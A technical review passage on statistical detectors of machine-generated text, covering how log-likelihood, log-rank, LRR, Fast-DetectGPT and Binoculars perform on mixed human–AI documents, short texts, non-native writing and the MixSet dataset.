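Like GLTR's bucket counts, an average ignores the order of its inputs, so rearranging the columns of passage A's table would leave every score unchanged. Rearranging the words themselves can change the scores, because the scoring model would then make new predictions. La Cava and Tagarelli use this effect in their own detector, which shuffles a text's sentences and measures how much its perplexity changes. The change is typically larger for machine text.

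LRR combines passages slightly differently from the other scores. If A and B formed one document and their token probabilities and ranks stayed the same, its log-likelihood score would be −1.75, exactly midway between theirs. Its LRR would be 1.69, below the midpoint of 1.79, because LRR is a ratio of two sums and passage A's larger log-ranks give it more weight.

All the scores also depend on the scoring model. For log-likelihood, a standard identity shows how. If a writer's words follow a distribution $S$ and the scoring model's predictions follow $Q$, the expected log-perplexity is

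$$H(S) + D_{\text{KL}}(S \,\|\, Q)$$

The first term is the entropy of the writer's choices. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the scoring model's predictions are from the writer's distribution and is zero if they match. A text can thus be hard to predict because its writer chose varied words or because the scoring model fits that kind of writing poorly, and the score does not distinguish these causes.

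Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *DivScore*, develop a related argument for specialised text. They write $P$ for the distribution of human text and $Q'$ for that of the generating model, and argue that the AUROC of any likelihood-based detector increases with

$$\delta = D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q') - D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, Q')$$

Detection is then easiest when human writing is far from the generating model's output and the scoring model is close to the generating model. The derivation is more useful as a rough guide than as a proof, because it assumes that the scores are normally distributed and drops the difference between the entropies of $P$ and $Q$ without explanation.

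Their experiments do show how unstable the scores can be. They asked several models to continue Australian legal documents from the first third, and scored the results with Mistral-7B. Log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.94 when DeepSeek-V3 wrote the continuations and 0.32 when GPT-4o did. The AUROC of mean rank fell from 0.68 to 0.30. Unlike in the social media results, both AUROCs were below 0.5 for GPT-4o, so a sign error in the rank score can't explain them. The human legal prose was easier for Mistral-7B to predict than GPT-4o's.

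The unseen prompt creates a similar mismatch. For example, the last token of passage A might be a surname from the prompt. It could have been the model's first choice given the prompt, but without the prompt it has a probability of 0.01 and a rank of 60, which moves every score in the table toward a human classification.

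## Accuracy on documents with a single author

Measuring how much accuracy a detector loses on mixed text requires knowing its accuracy on documents that are wholly human or wholly generated. Log-likelihood, log-rank and LRR are still standard baselines on such documents, and *C-HAT-Bench* (2026) includes them in its tests of partly generated Chinese text. Their AUROCs on text from recent models are mostly moderate and vary widely with the genre and the generating model. They miss most generated text at the very low false positive rates that would be needed to accuse someone of cheating.

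### Recent results for the three averages

Qing and colleagues collected human Chinese texts in five genres and had nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, write counterparts. Each detector used a fixed scoring model, with no adjustment for the genre or the generating model. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the nine models:

| Score | Film reviews | Exam essays | Q&A | News | Academic |
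|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-likelihood | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Mean log-rank | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| LRR | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Log-likelihood and log-rank score within 0.01 of each other in every genre. LRR scores lower than log-likelihood in four of the five genres, although it did better in all three genres of its original tests. Qing and colleagues attribute the low scores on news and academic writing to fluent generated prose that closely resembles human style.

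Accuracy depends on the generating model at least as much as on the genre. *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit for running detectors, includes results on English news and stories. Log-likelihood had AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.99 on text from Llama 3, but only 0.70 and 0.85 on text from GPT-4o. Log-rank did slightly worse than log-likelihood in nine of the ten combinations of dataset and generating model, although log-rank had done better in the early tests on GPT-2 and other models of that period.

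The newest models used to generate text in these tests date from 2025. Later models may be harder to detect, since GPT-5.1's books were about as unpredictable as human books.

### Why some log-rank results are close to chance

Khan and Andrews (2026), in *Non-Parametric Machine Text Detection via Multi-View Gaussian Processes*, report much lower numbers. With Falcon-7B as the scoring model, log-rank scored 0.50 on data from the PAN 2025 competition and 0.57 on news from the RAID benchmark.

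These AUROCs cover only false positive rates up to 1% and are rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.57 means that log-rank detected about 15% of the machine texts on average over this range, compared with 0.5% for guessing. A detector with a high ordinary AUROC can still score about 0.50 here, as the earlier example with an AUROC of 0.90 would.

The machine texts were also harder to detect than plain generated text. The PAN figures are for human openings that a model continued (0.500) and human drafts that a model polished (0.503), both of which are mixed text. The RAID figure is an average over eleven ways of disguising generated text, such as paraphrasing it or adding spelling mistakes. So none of these results measures log-rank's accuracy on unaltered documents with a single author.

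The strict range is probably not the whole explanation for the continued texts. Khan and Andrews also converted the scores into probabilities and computed the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the correct answer (0 or 1). Log-rank scored 0.247, barely better than the 0.25 a detector would get by always answering 50%. This suggests that log-rank carried little information about these texts at any threshold.

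Cui, Meng and Tang (2026), in *NormDetect*, also tested strict thresholds on RAID, again with Falcon-7B. At a target false positive rate of 0.1%, log-likelihood detected 14.5% of the machine texts, log-rank 13.0% and LRR 8.8%. Most of these texts were disguised too, but log-rank did far worse than in La Cava and Tagarelli's test on RAID, which used a different scoring model and a much looser threshold.

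### Human writing that is easy to predict

A strict threshold catches so little machine text partly because some human writing is just as predictable. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) measured the log-perplexity of several kinds of Czech text with Llama 3.2 1B. Human texts from a national corpus, mostly news and magazine articles, averaged 3.30, and their GPT-4o counterparts averaged 2.14. The scores were roughly normally distributed with standard deviations just under 0.3, so a threshold of 2.72, halfway between the averages, would catch about 98% of the generated texts and wrongly flag about 2% of the human ones.

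That threshold of 2.72 would wrongly flag much other human writing as machine-generated. Thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT averaged 2.34 and human-written Wikipedia articles averaged 2.40, and their standard deviations imply that roughly 85% of each would fall below the threshold.

Human prose can be predictable because it is formulaic, like the legal documents discussed earlier. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites a finding that literature reviews are particularly prone to false positives, presumably because of their formal style. Prose can also be predictable because the scoring model was trained on similar text, which Al Ali and colleagues suggest is why Wikipedia and online news scored low. This effect would be even stronger for a much-quoted speech or treaty, which a model may have partly memorised.

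### Non-native writers

In 2023, Liang and colleagues reported that detectors were biased against people writing in a second language. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays by Chinese students for the TOEFL, an English test, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays as machine-generated, but only 5.1% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 19.8% of the TOEFL essays, which had low perplexity.

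*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a follow-up experiment that pointed to vocabulary as a cause. The detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays as machine-generated after the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choices sound more like a native speaker's, and they flagged more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified the words.

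In a more recent test, Al Ali and colleagues ran the same two sets of essays through Plagramme, a commercial detector, which flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. The TOEFL rate is less than half that of the best detector in the 2023 study (48%), but the gap between the two sets is still large. Plagramme's verdicts on these essays were almost unrelated to their perplexity, so predictable wording doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap.

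In Czech, by contrast, essays by non-native speakers were less predictable than essays by native schoolchildren, with an average log-perplexity of 3.48 compared with 3.19. Al Ali and colleagues explain that a limited vocabulary makes text easier to predict and grammatical errors make it harder. Errors may have the larger effect in Czech because its word endings are more complex than those of English.

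A much larger study, *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026), tested detectors on 104,752 English documents that non-native writers sent to an editing service between 2018 and 2022. The results seem at first to show an extreme bias. Log-likelihood flagged 99.8% of the documents and log-rank flagged 100%, while LRR flagged 0.2%.

These rates reflect the cut-offs more than the writers. Park and colleagues rescaled every score to between 0 and 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. For log-likelihood, that cut-off is a score of −5, equivalent to a perplexity of about 148, and almost any competent prose would be flagged, whoever wrote it. The study also did not test native writers, so it does not establish whether they would have fared better.

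Its comparison of each document before and after editing is more informative, because the direction of a change in score does not depend on the cut-off. Human editing made the documents look slightly more machine-like on log-likelihood, log-rank and LRR, and heavier editing tended to shift them further. This fits the explanation from Czech, since correcting errors makes a text easier to predict.

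### Correcting for expected predictability

Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars are designed to allow for predictable writing. They test whether a text is more predictable than expected, given the scoring model's probabilities for the possible tokens at each position.

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, imagine replacing each token with a random draw from a model's prediction, while keeping the text before it fixed. They compare the log-probability of the actual tokens with that of the random draws:

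$$d(x) = \frac{\log p(x) - \tilde{\mu}}{\tilde{\sigma}}$$

Here $\log p(x)$ is the total log-probability of the passage, and $\tilde{\mu}$ and $\tilde{\sigma}$ are the mean and standard deviation of that total over the random draws. A higher score suggests machine writing. If the same model makes the draws and scores them, $-\tilde{\mu}$ is the sum of the entropies at each position, so the numerator is the log-likelihood plus this total entropy.

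Fast-DetectGPT gives more weight to the model's most probable word when other words were also likely. After "bed and", a model might give "breakfast" a probability of 0.99 and one alternative 0.01. The log-probability of "breakfast" is then −0.01 in base 2, which log-likelihood scores as very machine-like. But the expected log-probability was −0.08, so the word adds only 0.07 to the numerator of Fast-DetectGPT. After "The cat slept on the" in the earlier example, "sofa" has a log-probability of −1 against an expected −1.875, so it adds 0.875, about 13 times as much as "breakfast".

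Fast-DetectGPT typically scores human passages near 0 and generated ones around 3. When the model that generated the text also scored it, Fast-DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.99 across five models from the GPT-2 era, compared with 0.93 for LRR, 0.90 for log-rank and 0.87 for log-likelihood. Its AUROC was 0.93 on ChatGPT and GPT-4 text, which other models had to score. It also ran about 340 times as fast as DetectGPT because it doesn't need reworded copies of the text.

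Binoculars, which Hans and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes the comparison with a ratio and two related models. One is usually a base model and the other its instruction-tuned version. For a text with $t$ tokens, the score is

$$B(x) = \frac{-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p_2(x_i)}{-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\sum_{v \in V} p_1(v)\,\log p_2(v)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two models' predictions at position $i$, given the preceding tokens. The numerator is the text's log-perplexity under the second model. The denominator is how surprising the first model's predictions are to the second model on average, and it is larger where many continuations are plausible. A low ratio suggests machine writing. If both models made the toy prediction above, "sofa" would give a ratio of 1/1.875 = 0.53 and "floor" a ratio of 3/1.875 = 1.6.

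The correction can fail on memorised passages. In ordinary prose, a few fixed phrases like "bed and breakfast" hardly affect the ratio, because they add little to either sum. But if every token in a memorised passage were as predictable as "breakfast" is after "bed and", the ratio would be about 0.18, which would look extremely machine-like.

Quaremba and colleagues compared these detectors on 16 test sets, many of which include disguised machine text. Some of the AUROCs were:

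| Test set | Log-likelihood | LRR | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 text (RAID) | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Llama text (RAID) | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| News (DetectRL) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Reddit posts (DetectRL) | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| First paragraphs (TSM) | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

Binoculars beat log-likelihood on all 16 sets, while Fast-DetectGPT did worse than log-likelihood on six. None of the four methods worked well on the first paragraphs from TSM, a benchmark of different writing tasks. A RoBERTa classifier trained on the same task had an AUROC of 0.94, so the paragraphs contained differences that the four methods failed to detect.

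The correction helps more at strict thresholds. In the RAID test by Cui and colleagues, Fast-DetectGPT detected 60.3% of the machine texts, Binoculars 41.3% and log-likelihood 14.5%. Binoculars detected 75.5% of the undisguised texts. Its overall figure was lower partly because it detected under 5% of the texts with invisible characters or look-alike letters, which break words into unusual tokens.

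These gains depend heavily on the scoring models, and newer models can give worse results. When Cui and colleagues replaced the two Falcon-7B models with the newer Gemma-4-12B pair, the detection rate of Fast-DetectGPT fell from 60.3% to 0.2% and that of Binoculars from 41.3% to 0.7%. The rate for log-likelihood also fell but stayed higher, at 4.5%.

It is less clear how far the correction protects non-native writers. Park and colleagues report a false positive rate of 25.2% for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.0% for Binoculars. But their cut-off for Fast-DetectGPT appears to be a score of 0, which is typical of human text. Their printed formula for Binoculars treats a high ratio as a sign of machine-generated text, when a low ratio is the sign. If they ran it that way, the 0.0% doesn't show that Binoculars is fair to these writers.

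### Turning a score into a flag

A detector's operator can set a threshold using only human text. For example, a school might have 1,000 essays that students wrote before ChatGPT existed. To fix the false positive rate at 5%, the school sets the threshold so that the detector flags the 50 essays with the most machine-like scores. The detection rate is then the share of generated essays that the detector flags at this threshold.

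The 5% rate will hold only for similar essays. Cui and colleagues set each detector's threshold on 3,000 human texts, split equally among eight genres, and then checked it on 7,521 others. At a target false positive rate of 0.1%, only about three of the 3,000 texts determine the threshold, so it is easy to set it wrongly. Binoculars flagged 7 of the new texts, which was on target. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 21, nearly three times the target rate, so some of its advantage in detection came from a threshold that also flagged more human texts. Its false positives were a particular problem in poetry and Reddit posts. An overall rate can hide such differences between genres, so Cui and colleagues also checked each genre separately.

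Length also matters, because an average over fewer tokens varies more by chance. Suppose a human writer's tokens have an average log-probability of −3.0 with a standard deviation of 2.5, and the threshold is −2.7. If the tokens are independent, about 0.4% of the writer's 500-token texts would cross the threshold, compared with about 20% of the 50-token texts. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts below its suggested minimum of 300 words.

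Fast-DetectGPT divides by a standard deviation, but its scores still depend on length. If the tokens' log-probabilities exceed their expected values by the same average amount, the score grows with the square root of the number of tokens. A generated passage that scores 3 at 100 tokens would score 1.5 at 25, so a detector with a single threshold would miss more short passages.

One solution is to set a separate threshold for each range of text lengths. Cui and colleagues tested such a method with Binoculars, after cleaning up the disguised characters. Compared with a single threshold, it reduced the number of wrongly flagged human texts from 7 to 5, but it also lowered the detection rate from 50.5% to 46.7%.

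Even with a well-chosen threshold, many flags can be wrong. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 essays are generated, and that a detector has a 60% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated essays | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Human essays | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

Only 60 of the 105 flags are correct, a precision of 57%. The other 45 fall on students who wrote their own essays. Precision is low even though the detector wrongly flags only 5% of human essays, because there are nine times as many human essays as generated ones.

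Precision also depends on how common generated essays are. If only 20 of the 1,000 were generated, the same detector would correctly flag 12 and wrongly flag 49. The threshold may also have been set using essays by a different group of students. If the detector had the same 23.1% false positive rate on the original 900 human essays as Plagramme had on the TOEFL essays, it would wrongly flag about 208 of them.

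## Why averaging over a mixed document weakens the signal

Each of the 1,000 essays in the last example was wholly human or wholly generated. If a student writes four-fifths of an essay and a model writes the rest, a log-likelihood detector averages over both authors' tokens, and the student's tokens pull the score towards the human range.

### The dilution formula

Suppose that human tokens have an average log-probability of $\mu_H$ and generated tokens have a higher average, $\mu_M$. The gap between the two is $D = \mu_M - \mu_H$. If a model wrote a fraction $f$ of a document's tokens, the expected score is

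$$(1-f)\,\mu_H + f\,\mu_M = \mu_H + fD$$

When 20% of a document is generated, its score moves only one-fifth of the way from the human average to the machine average. PaLD, a method covered later, uses this shift to estimate the generated share.

Whether anyone can notice a shift of $fD$ depends on how much the scores of human documents vary. Individual tokens vary around a document's average with a standard deviation of $s$, and averaging over $N$ independent tokens reduces this token noise to $s/\sqrt{N}$. The underlying average also differs between documents, because some topics, genres and writers are more predictable than others. If these differences have a standard deviation of $t$, the separation between mixed and human documents, in standard deviations, is

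$$d = \frac{fD}{\sqrt{s^2/N + t^2}}$$

AUROC compares one random mixed document with one random human document. The difference between their scores averages $fD$, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single score. If the scores are normally distributed, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

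### A worked example

As an illustration with assumed values, let $D$ be 0.6, $s$ be 3 and $N$ be 500 tokens. If all documents have the same underlying average ($t = 0$), the only variation is token noise, with a standard deviation of $3/\sqrt{500} = 0.134$. A wholly generated text then scores 4.5 standard deviations above the human average, while a text that is 20% generated scores only 0.12 above it, or 0.9 standard deviations.

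| Generated share | AUROC, $t = 0$ | AUROC, $t = 0.3$ | Detection rate at a 5% false positive rate, $t = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.999 | 0.90 | 57% |
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.74 | 23% |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.60 | 10% |
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.55 | 7% |

With $t = 0.3$, the detector flags 10% of the documents that are 20% machine-written, only twice its rate for fully human documents.

Mixing does not make the generated passage itself harder to detect. If the 100 generated tokens form a single passage and the detector scores only that passage, the AUROC is 0.84 with $t = 0.3$, compared with 0.60 for the whole document. Even a single 25-token sentence has an AUROC of 0.76 with $t = 0$ and 0.74 with $t = 0.3$. But these figures apply only if someone has already picked out the right text. A detector that checks each of the 20 sentences in a human document at a 5% false positive rate will wrongly flag one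 of them on average.

### What a longer text can fix

Adding text reduces the token noise but not the differences between documents. If the example document grows from 500 to 5,000 tokens and the share stays at 20%, the AUROC rises from 0.74 to 0.98 with $t = 0$, but only from 0.60 to 0.61 with $t = 0.3$.

When $t = 0$, a longer document can make up for dilution, but the length needed for a given AUROC grows with $1/f^2$. A document that is 20% generated therefore needs 25 times as many tokens as a wholly generated one, and matching the table's AUROC of 0.999 would take 12,500 tokens. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) derive a similar rule for wholly generated text, in which the required length grows with the inverse square of the gap per token.

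They also measured the effect of length on real text. They cut Wikipedia articles, news stories and product reviews, along with passages by Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to their first 10 to 200 tokens. GPT-2 supplied the log-likelihood and log-rank scores. With a separate threshold for each length, set for a 5% false positive rate, the detection rates were:

| Tokens | Log-likelihood | Log-rank | Binoculars |
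|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7% | 2.9% | 10.5% |
| 50 | 9.7% | 9.4% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 21.1% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 36.3% | 37.0% | 59.1% |

At 10 tokens, log-likelihood and log-rank were no better than flagging texts at random. Detection also differed greatly between the generating models, which the averages don't show. At 200 tokens, log-likelihood detected 61.1% of the Llama texts but only 11.5% of the Mistral ones, so $D$ must be much smaller for Mistral.

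These data give rough estimates of the formula's parameters. The log-likelihood scores of the human texts had a standard deviation of 1.37 at 10 tokens and 0.42 at 200. Values of about 4.2 for $s$ and 0.3 for $t$ would produce both figures, but the average score and the mix of genres also changed with length, which makes the estimates less reliable. With these values and the observed gap of 0.46 at 200 tokens, the formula predicts an AUROC of 0.78 for 200-token texts that are wholly generated and 0.56 for those that are 20% generated.

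Genre probably explains part of that $t$. At 50 tokens, the log-likelihood threshold that flagged about 5% of all the human texts flagged 13.2% of the Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of the news passages.

The estimate of $t$ also casts doubt on Janga and Zhan's extrapolation that log-likelihood would detect 80% of machine texts at about 1,100 tokens, because their calculation treats all the variation as token noise. If $t$ is 0.3 and the gap stays at 0.46, the detection rate would level off just below 50%, however long the text. The gap might keep growing with length, since it was only 0.13 at 10 tokens, but they tested no text longer than 200 tokens.

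Detection also improved with length in other experiments. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection*, tested two zero-shot detectors, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, and two trained detectors on encyclopedia text and stories. AUROC generally rose with length for both kinds. In *DetectRL-X* (2026), a benchmark in eight languages, the average F1 of log-likelihood rose from 30% to 40% as the texts became four times as long, although F1 for Russian fell between the middle length and the longest.

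In an older experiment, reported in *Test Security in Remote Testing Age*, Hao and Fauss (2024) took human essays from a high-stakes writing test and had ChatGPT answer the same questions, telling it to add typos and grammatical errors. The essays averaged 400 to 600 words. GPT-2 perplexity separated the whole essays almost perfectly, but was clearly less accurate on single sentences from them. Hao and Fauss then scored only the opening words of 200 human and 200 generated essays, adding 10 words at a time. Below about 100 words, the two groups were generally difficult to separate. ChatGPT's essays of that period were unusually easy to detect, so 100 words is not a safe minimum for text from newer models.

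How much text a detector needs depends on the detector as well as the text. Quaremba and colleagues trained two linear probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, on scientific abstracts of different lengths. The probes had AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.85 on 25 characters, and at least 0.99 on 200 characters, or roughly 40 tokens. A fine-tuned RoBERTa did about as well. These detectors had an advantage because they were trained on the same kind of text they were tested on, but their results show that short passages can contain much more evidence than an average log-probability captures.

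### Thresholds for short passages

Anyone who scores single passages of a mixed document also needs to know what scores human-written passages of the same length get. The earlier example of a writer's 50-token and 500-token texts assumed that the average score does not change with length.

The assumption holds for Binoculars but not for log-likelihood. In Janga and Zhan's tests, human texts had an average Binoculars score of 0.899 at every length. A threshold set for a 5% false positive rate at 200 tokens flagged 29.4% of the 10-token human texts, because the scores of short texts vary more. The equivalent threshold for log-likelihood flagged only 1.0%.

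Log-likelihood flagged so few because the first tokens of a text have little context and are hard to predict. Human texts averaged −5.48 over their first 10 tokens, compared with −3.46 over their first 200. This protects the writers of short texts from false accusations, but it also makes the detector miss short generated texts. Kashtan and Kipnis (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, handle the problem by comparing each sentence only with sentences of the same length. They leave out sentences of about 10 tokens or fewer, on which they found perplexity ineffective.

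### Comparing parts of the same document

Comparing parts of a document with each other, instead of with other people's writing, can reduce the effect of $t$. If a student's simple vocabulary raises the score of every paragraph by 0.3, subtracting one paragraph's score from another's removes the 0.3. The detector also doesn't need a fixed threshold for machine-like text, which Li and colleagues describe in their change-point study as hard to choose in advance.

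In the worked example with $t = 0.3$, the detector could subtract the average of the 400 human tokens from that of the 100 generated ones. The difference has an expected value of 0.6 and a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{3^2}{100} + \frac{3^2}{400}} = 0.34$$

This gives an AUROC of 0.90 when compared with the same calculation on a wholly human document. Scoring the passage alone gives 0.84, and averaging over the whole document gives 0.60.

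The comparison hardly helps with a single sentence. For 25 generated tokens and 475 human ones, the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.74 for the sentence alone. The token noise in a sentence that short is 0.6, so removing differences of 0.3 between documents has little effect. Both calculations assume that the detector knows which tokens to compare, whereas change-point methods have to search for the boundary.

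Subtraction can also remove evidence. In a wholly generated document, every part has the same raised average, so comparing the parts shows no more contrast than in a wholly human document. The detector still needs an outside reference to tell the two apart.

Writers and topics also vary within a document. *AI-generated text boundary detection with RoFT* (Kushnareva, Gaintseva and colleagues, 2023) tested detectors on finding where ten-sentence texts switched from a human to a model. Human stories tended to have two or three peaks in perplexity, for example at a plot twist, and the detectors could mistake the fall after a peak for the start of generated text. Kashtan and Kipnis found that the first sentence of a paragraph tends to have higher perplexity than the sentences after it.

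The start of a document causes a similar and larger problem. If human texts average −5.48 over their first 10 tokens and −3.46 over 200, tokens 11 to 200 must average about −3.4. That rise of roughly 2 is more than four times the gap between human and machine text in the same experiment, so a detector that compares the opening words of a human essay with the rest could wrongly label the rest as machine-written. Part of the rise may come from a change in genres, since news made up a third of the human texts at 10 tokens but only 2.5% at 200.

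### Correlated tokens and another author's context

The formula treats tokens as independent, but neighbouring tokens often share a topic or belong to the same phrase. An unusual topic can make many of them improbable at once. Janga and Zhan allow for this by replacing $N$ with a smaller effective number of tokens, $\rho N$. In their simulation, each token's value had a correlation of 0.3 with the next one's, which gives a $\rho$ of 0.54. The 500 tokens in the worked example would then count as about 270, and the AUROC at a 20% share with $t = 0$ would be 0.68 instead of 0.74. They chose the correlation of 0.3 for the simulation, and real text could have a higher or lower value.

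The scoring model predicts each token from all the text before it, including text by the other author. The formula also leaves out this effect, because it treats a token's log-probability as depending only on who wrote that token. Suppose a generated paragraph introduces a rare surname and the student repeats it in the next sentence. The surname is easier to predict the second time, so the student's sentence looks more machine-like than it would on its own. A change of style can have the opposite effect by making the next author's words harder to predict.

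In *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much earlier text changes each token's probability. They scored every token twice with Falcon-7B, once given all the preceding text and once given only the token immediately before it. The first log-probability minus the second is positive if the earlier text made the token more likely and negative if it made it less likely. They then subtracted the difference expected under the scoring model at that position and combined the results into a document score.

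This score had an average AUROC of 0.95 on three collections of unedited text, compared with 0.58 for log-likelihood from the same model. Without the subtraction, its AUROC was 33 to 36 percentage points lower. Human and generated tokens therefore differ in how they relate to earlier text, so it matters who wrote that text. But Tang and colleagues did not test what happens where the author changes, so the size of the error in a mixed document is unknown.

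The edited documents tested included human drafts that a model had revised and generated drafts that a person or program had made to look more human. The score identified the source of the original draft (AUROC 0.89) better than the source of the final wording (0.65), with each source being either human or machine. A detector that uses context may therefore detect traces of the original draft that remain after editing.

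The words before a passage can change a detector's accuracy even when the passage stays the same, as Taguchi and colleagues found when they supplied the original prompt. *Glimpse* (2024), which adapts these detectors to proprietary scoring models, reports a related effect with general instructions. With GPT-4 as the scoring model, detection accuracy was 0.73 with nothing before the passage and 0.97 with one handwritten prompt. Prompts made less difference with GPT-3.5, and less still with two base models. The scoring model also processes another author's preceding paragraph before it predicts the passage, though such a paragraph is not the same as a prompt.

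A detector can avoid this interference by scoring each sentence separately, as Kashtan and Kipnis do, but the opening words of every sentence then become hard to predict. The detector also loses useful evidence, because a model generates each sentence partly from the one before it. Kashtan and Kipnis suggest that including the preceding sentence could make their test stronger.

Scores computed separately for each sentence also don't combine into the score of a continuous passage. For log-likelihood, Li and colleagues prove that averaging sentence scores, weighted by length, gives the same comparison between two segments as scoring each segment as a whole. But the proof assumes that earlier sentences don't affect the probabilities of later tokens, and in language models they do.

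## MixSet: human and machine text revised by the other

The dilution formula assumes that every token has one author. That is reasonable when a model adds whole passages, but not when it polishes a human's sentences. Zhang and colleagues built the MixSet dataset to study such revisions, and it provided an early direct test of log-likelihood, log-rank and GLTR on mixed text. All three did badly, although the published scores probably reflect the thresholds as much as the mixed authorship.

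### Twelve sets of revised texts

MixSet contains 3,600 mixed texts of 50 to 250 words, in twelve sets of 300. Eight sets began as human writing: emails, BBC news, game reviews, paper abstracts, TED talks and blog posts. GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B each revised these texts in four ways:

- Word-level polishing corrects errors and replaces poorly chosen words, but keeps the sentence structure.
- Sentence-level polishing reworks the sentences for fluency and clarity.
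- Completion keeps the first third of a text and generates the rest.
- Rewriting extracts the main ideas and keywords and generates a new passage from them.

The other four sets began as machine-generated answers to questions. Eight people spent 280 hours making the answers sound more natural, changing only words and phrases in one set and whole sentences in another. For the last two sets, GPT-4 and Llama 2 "humanised" the answers by adding things like typos, slang, hashtags and invented links. One revised answer about the history of coffee included "OMG did you kno that, like, the first cuppa joe". Zhang and colleagues count this as human revision, but people only reviewed and corrected what the models produced.

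### Detectors trained on unmixed text

In their first experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a logistic regression for each score on 10,000 texts, each entirely human or entirely machine-generated. These are the percentages of texts that the detectors then flagged as machine-generated:

| Text | Log-likelihood | Log-rank | GLTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, unaltered | 22% | 21% | 21% |
| Human, words polished by GPT-4 | 45% | 38% | 28% |
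| Human, sentences polished by GPT-4 | 41% | 35% | 31% |
| Human, rewritten by GPT-4 | 29% | 24% | 18% |
| Human opening, completed by GPT-4 | 56% | 52% | 39% |
| Machine, words adapted by people | 79% | 78% | 78% |
| Machine, humanised by GPT-4 | 8% | 9% | 5% |
| Machine, unaltered | 87% | 85% | 84% |

Most of the mixed sets fall between the unaltered human and machine sets. Log-likelihood performed close to chance on several of them. It flagged Llama 2's revisions more often than GPT-4's, at rates from 51% for sentence-level polishing to 82% for completion.

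The amount of generated wording doesn't explain these rates. GPT-4 composed every sentence of its rewrites, yet log-likelihood flagged only 29% of them, not much more than the 22% for unaltered human texts. One reason may be that revision can make a text either more or less predictable. Correcting errors makes it easier to predict, but GPT-4 also replaced common words with rarer ones. In an abstract about planetary orbits, for example, it changed "based on a time regularisation" to "grounded in a temporal regularization".

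Part of the gap between 22% and 87% could also reflect genre, because the machine texts answer questions while the human texts are emails, reviews, talks and so on. GLTR's original test had a similar problem. Polishing an email doesn't change its genre, which would help keep the email's score near those of the human texts.

### Retraining with mixed text labelled as machine

For the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues added 3,000 of the mixed texts to the training data and labelled them as machine-generated. They did the same with Radar, a fully trained detector.

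| Detector | Mean F1, mixed text | F1, pure text | AUROC, pure text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.624 | 0.834 | 0.931 |
| Log-rank | 0.615 | 0.821 | 0.922 |
| GLTR | 0.588 | 0.818 | 0.920 |
| Radar | 0.876 | 0.997 | 1.000 |

An F1 of 0.624 is lower than the 0.667 that a detector would get by flagging every text in a test with equal numbers of human and machine texts. Such a detector would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues state in an appendix that they used equal numbers of human and machine texts, but the passage is about the training data, so the test may have had a different balance.

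The scores suggest that the mixed-text tests were balanced too. After training, 600 mixed texts remained, or 50 for each of the twelve sets. DistilBERT, another trained detector, scored exactly 0.667 on eleven of the sets, the score it would get by flagging all 50 mixed texts and all 50 human texts. If the tests were balanced, log-likelihood, log-rank and GLTR all did worse on average than a detector that flags everything.

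The number of errors can also be worked out from the scores. F1 is twice the number of correct flags, divided by that same number plus the false positives and the misses. With 50 mixed texts per set, all twelve of log-likelihood's scores fit 42 false positives. For example, 49 correct flags, 42 false positives and one miss give 98/141, or 0.695. Some of the sets were:

| Revision | F1 for log-likelihood | Mixed texts flagged | Human texts flagged |
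|---|---|---|---|
| Completed by GPT-4 | 0.695 | 49 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Words adapted by people | 0.667 | 46 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Words polished by GPT-4 | 0.627 | 42 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 | 0.492 | 30 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Humanised by GPT-4 | 0.386 | 22 of 50 | 42 of 50 |

The last two columns are reconstructed from the published F1 scores, and the final one assumes a balanced test. They show that the best score means little, because log-likelihood flagged nearly all the completed texts but also 84% of the human ones. It flagged polished and unpolished human texts equally often.

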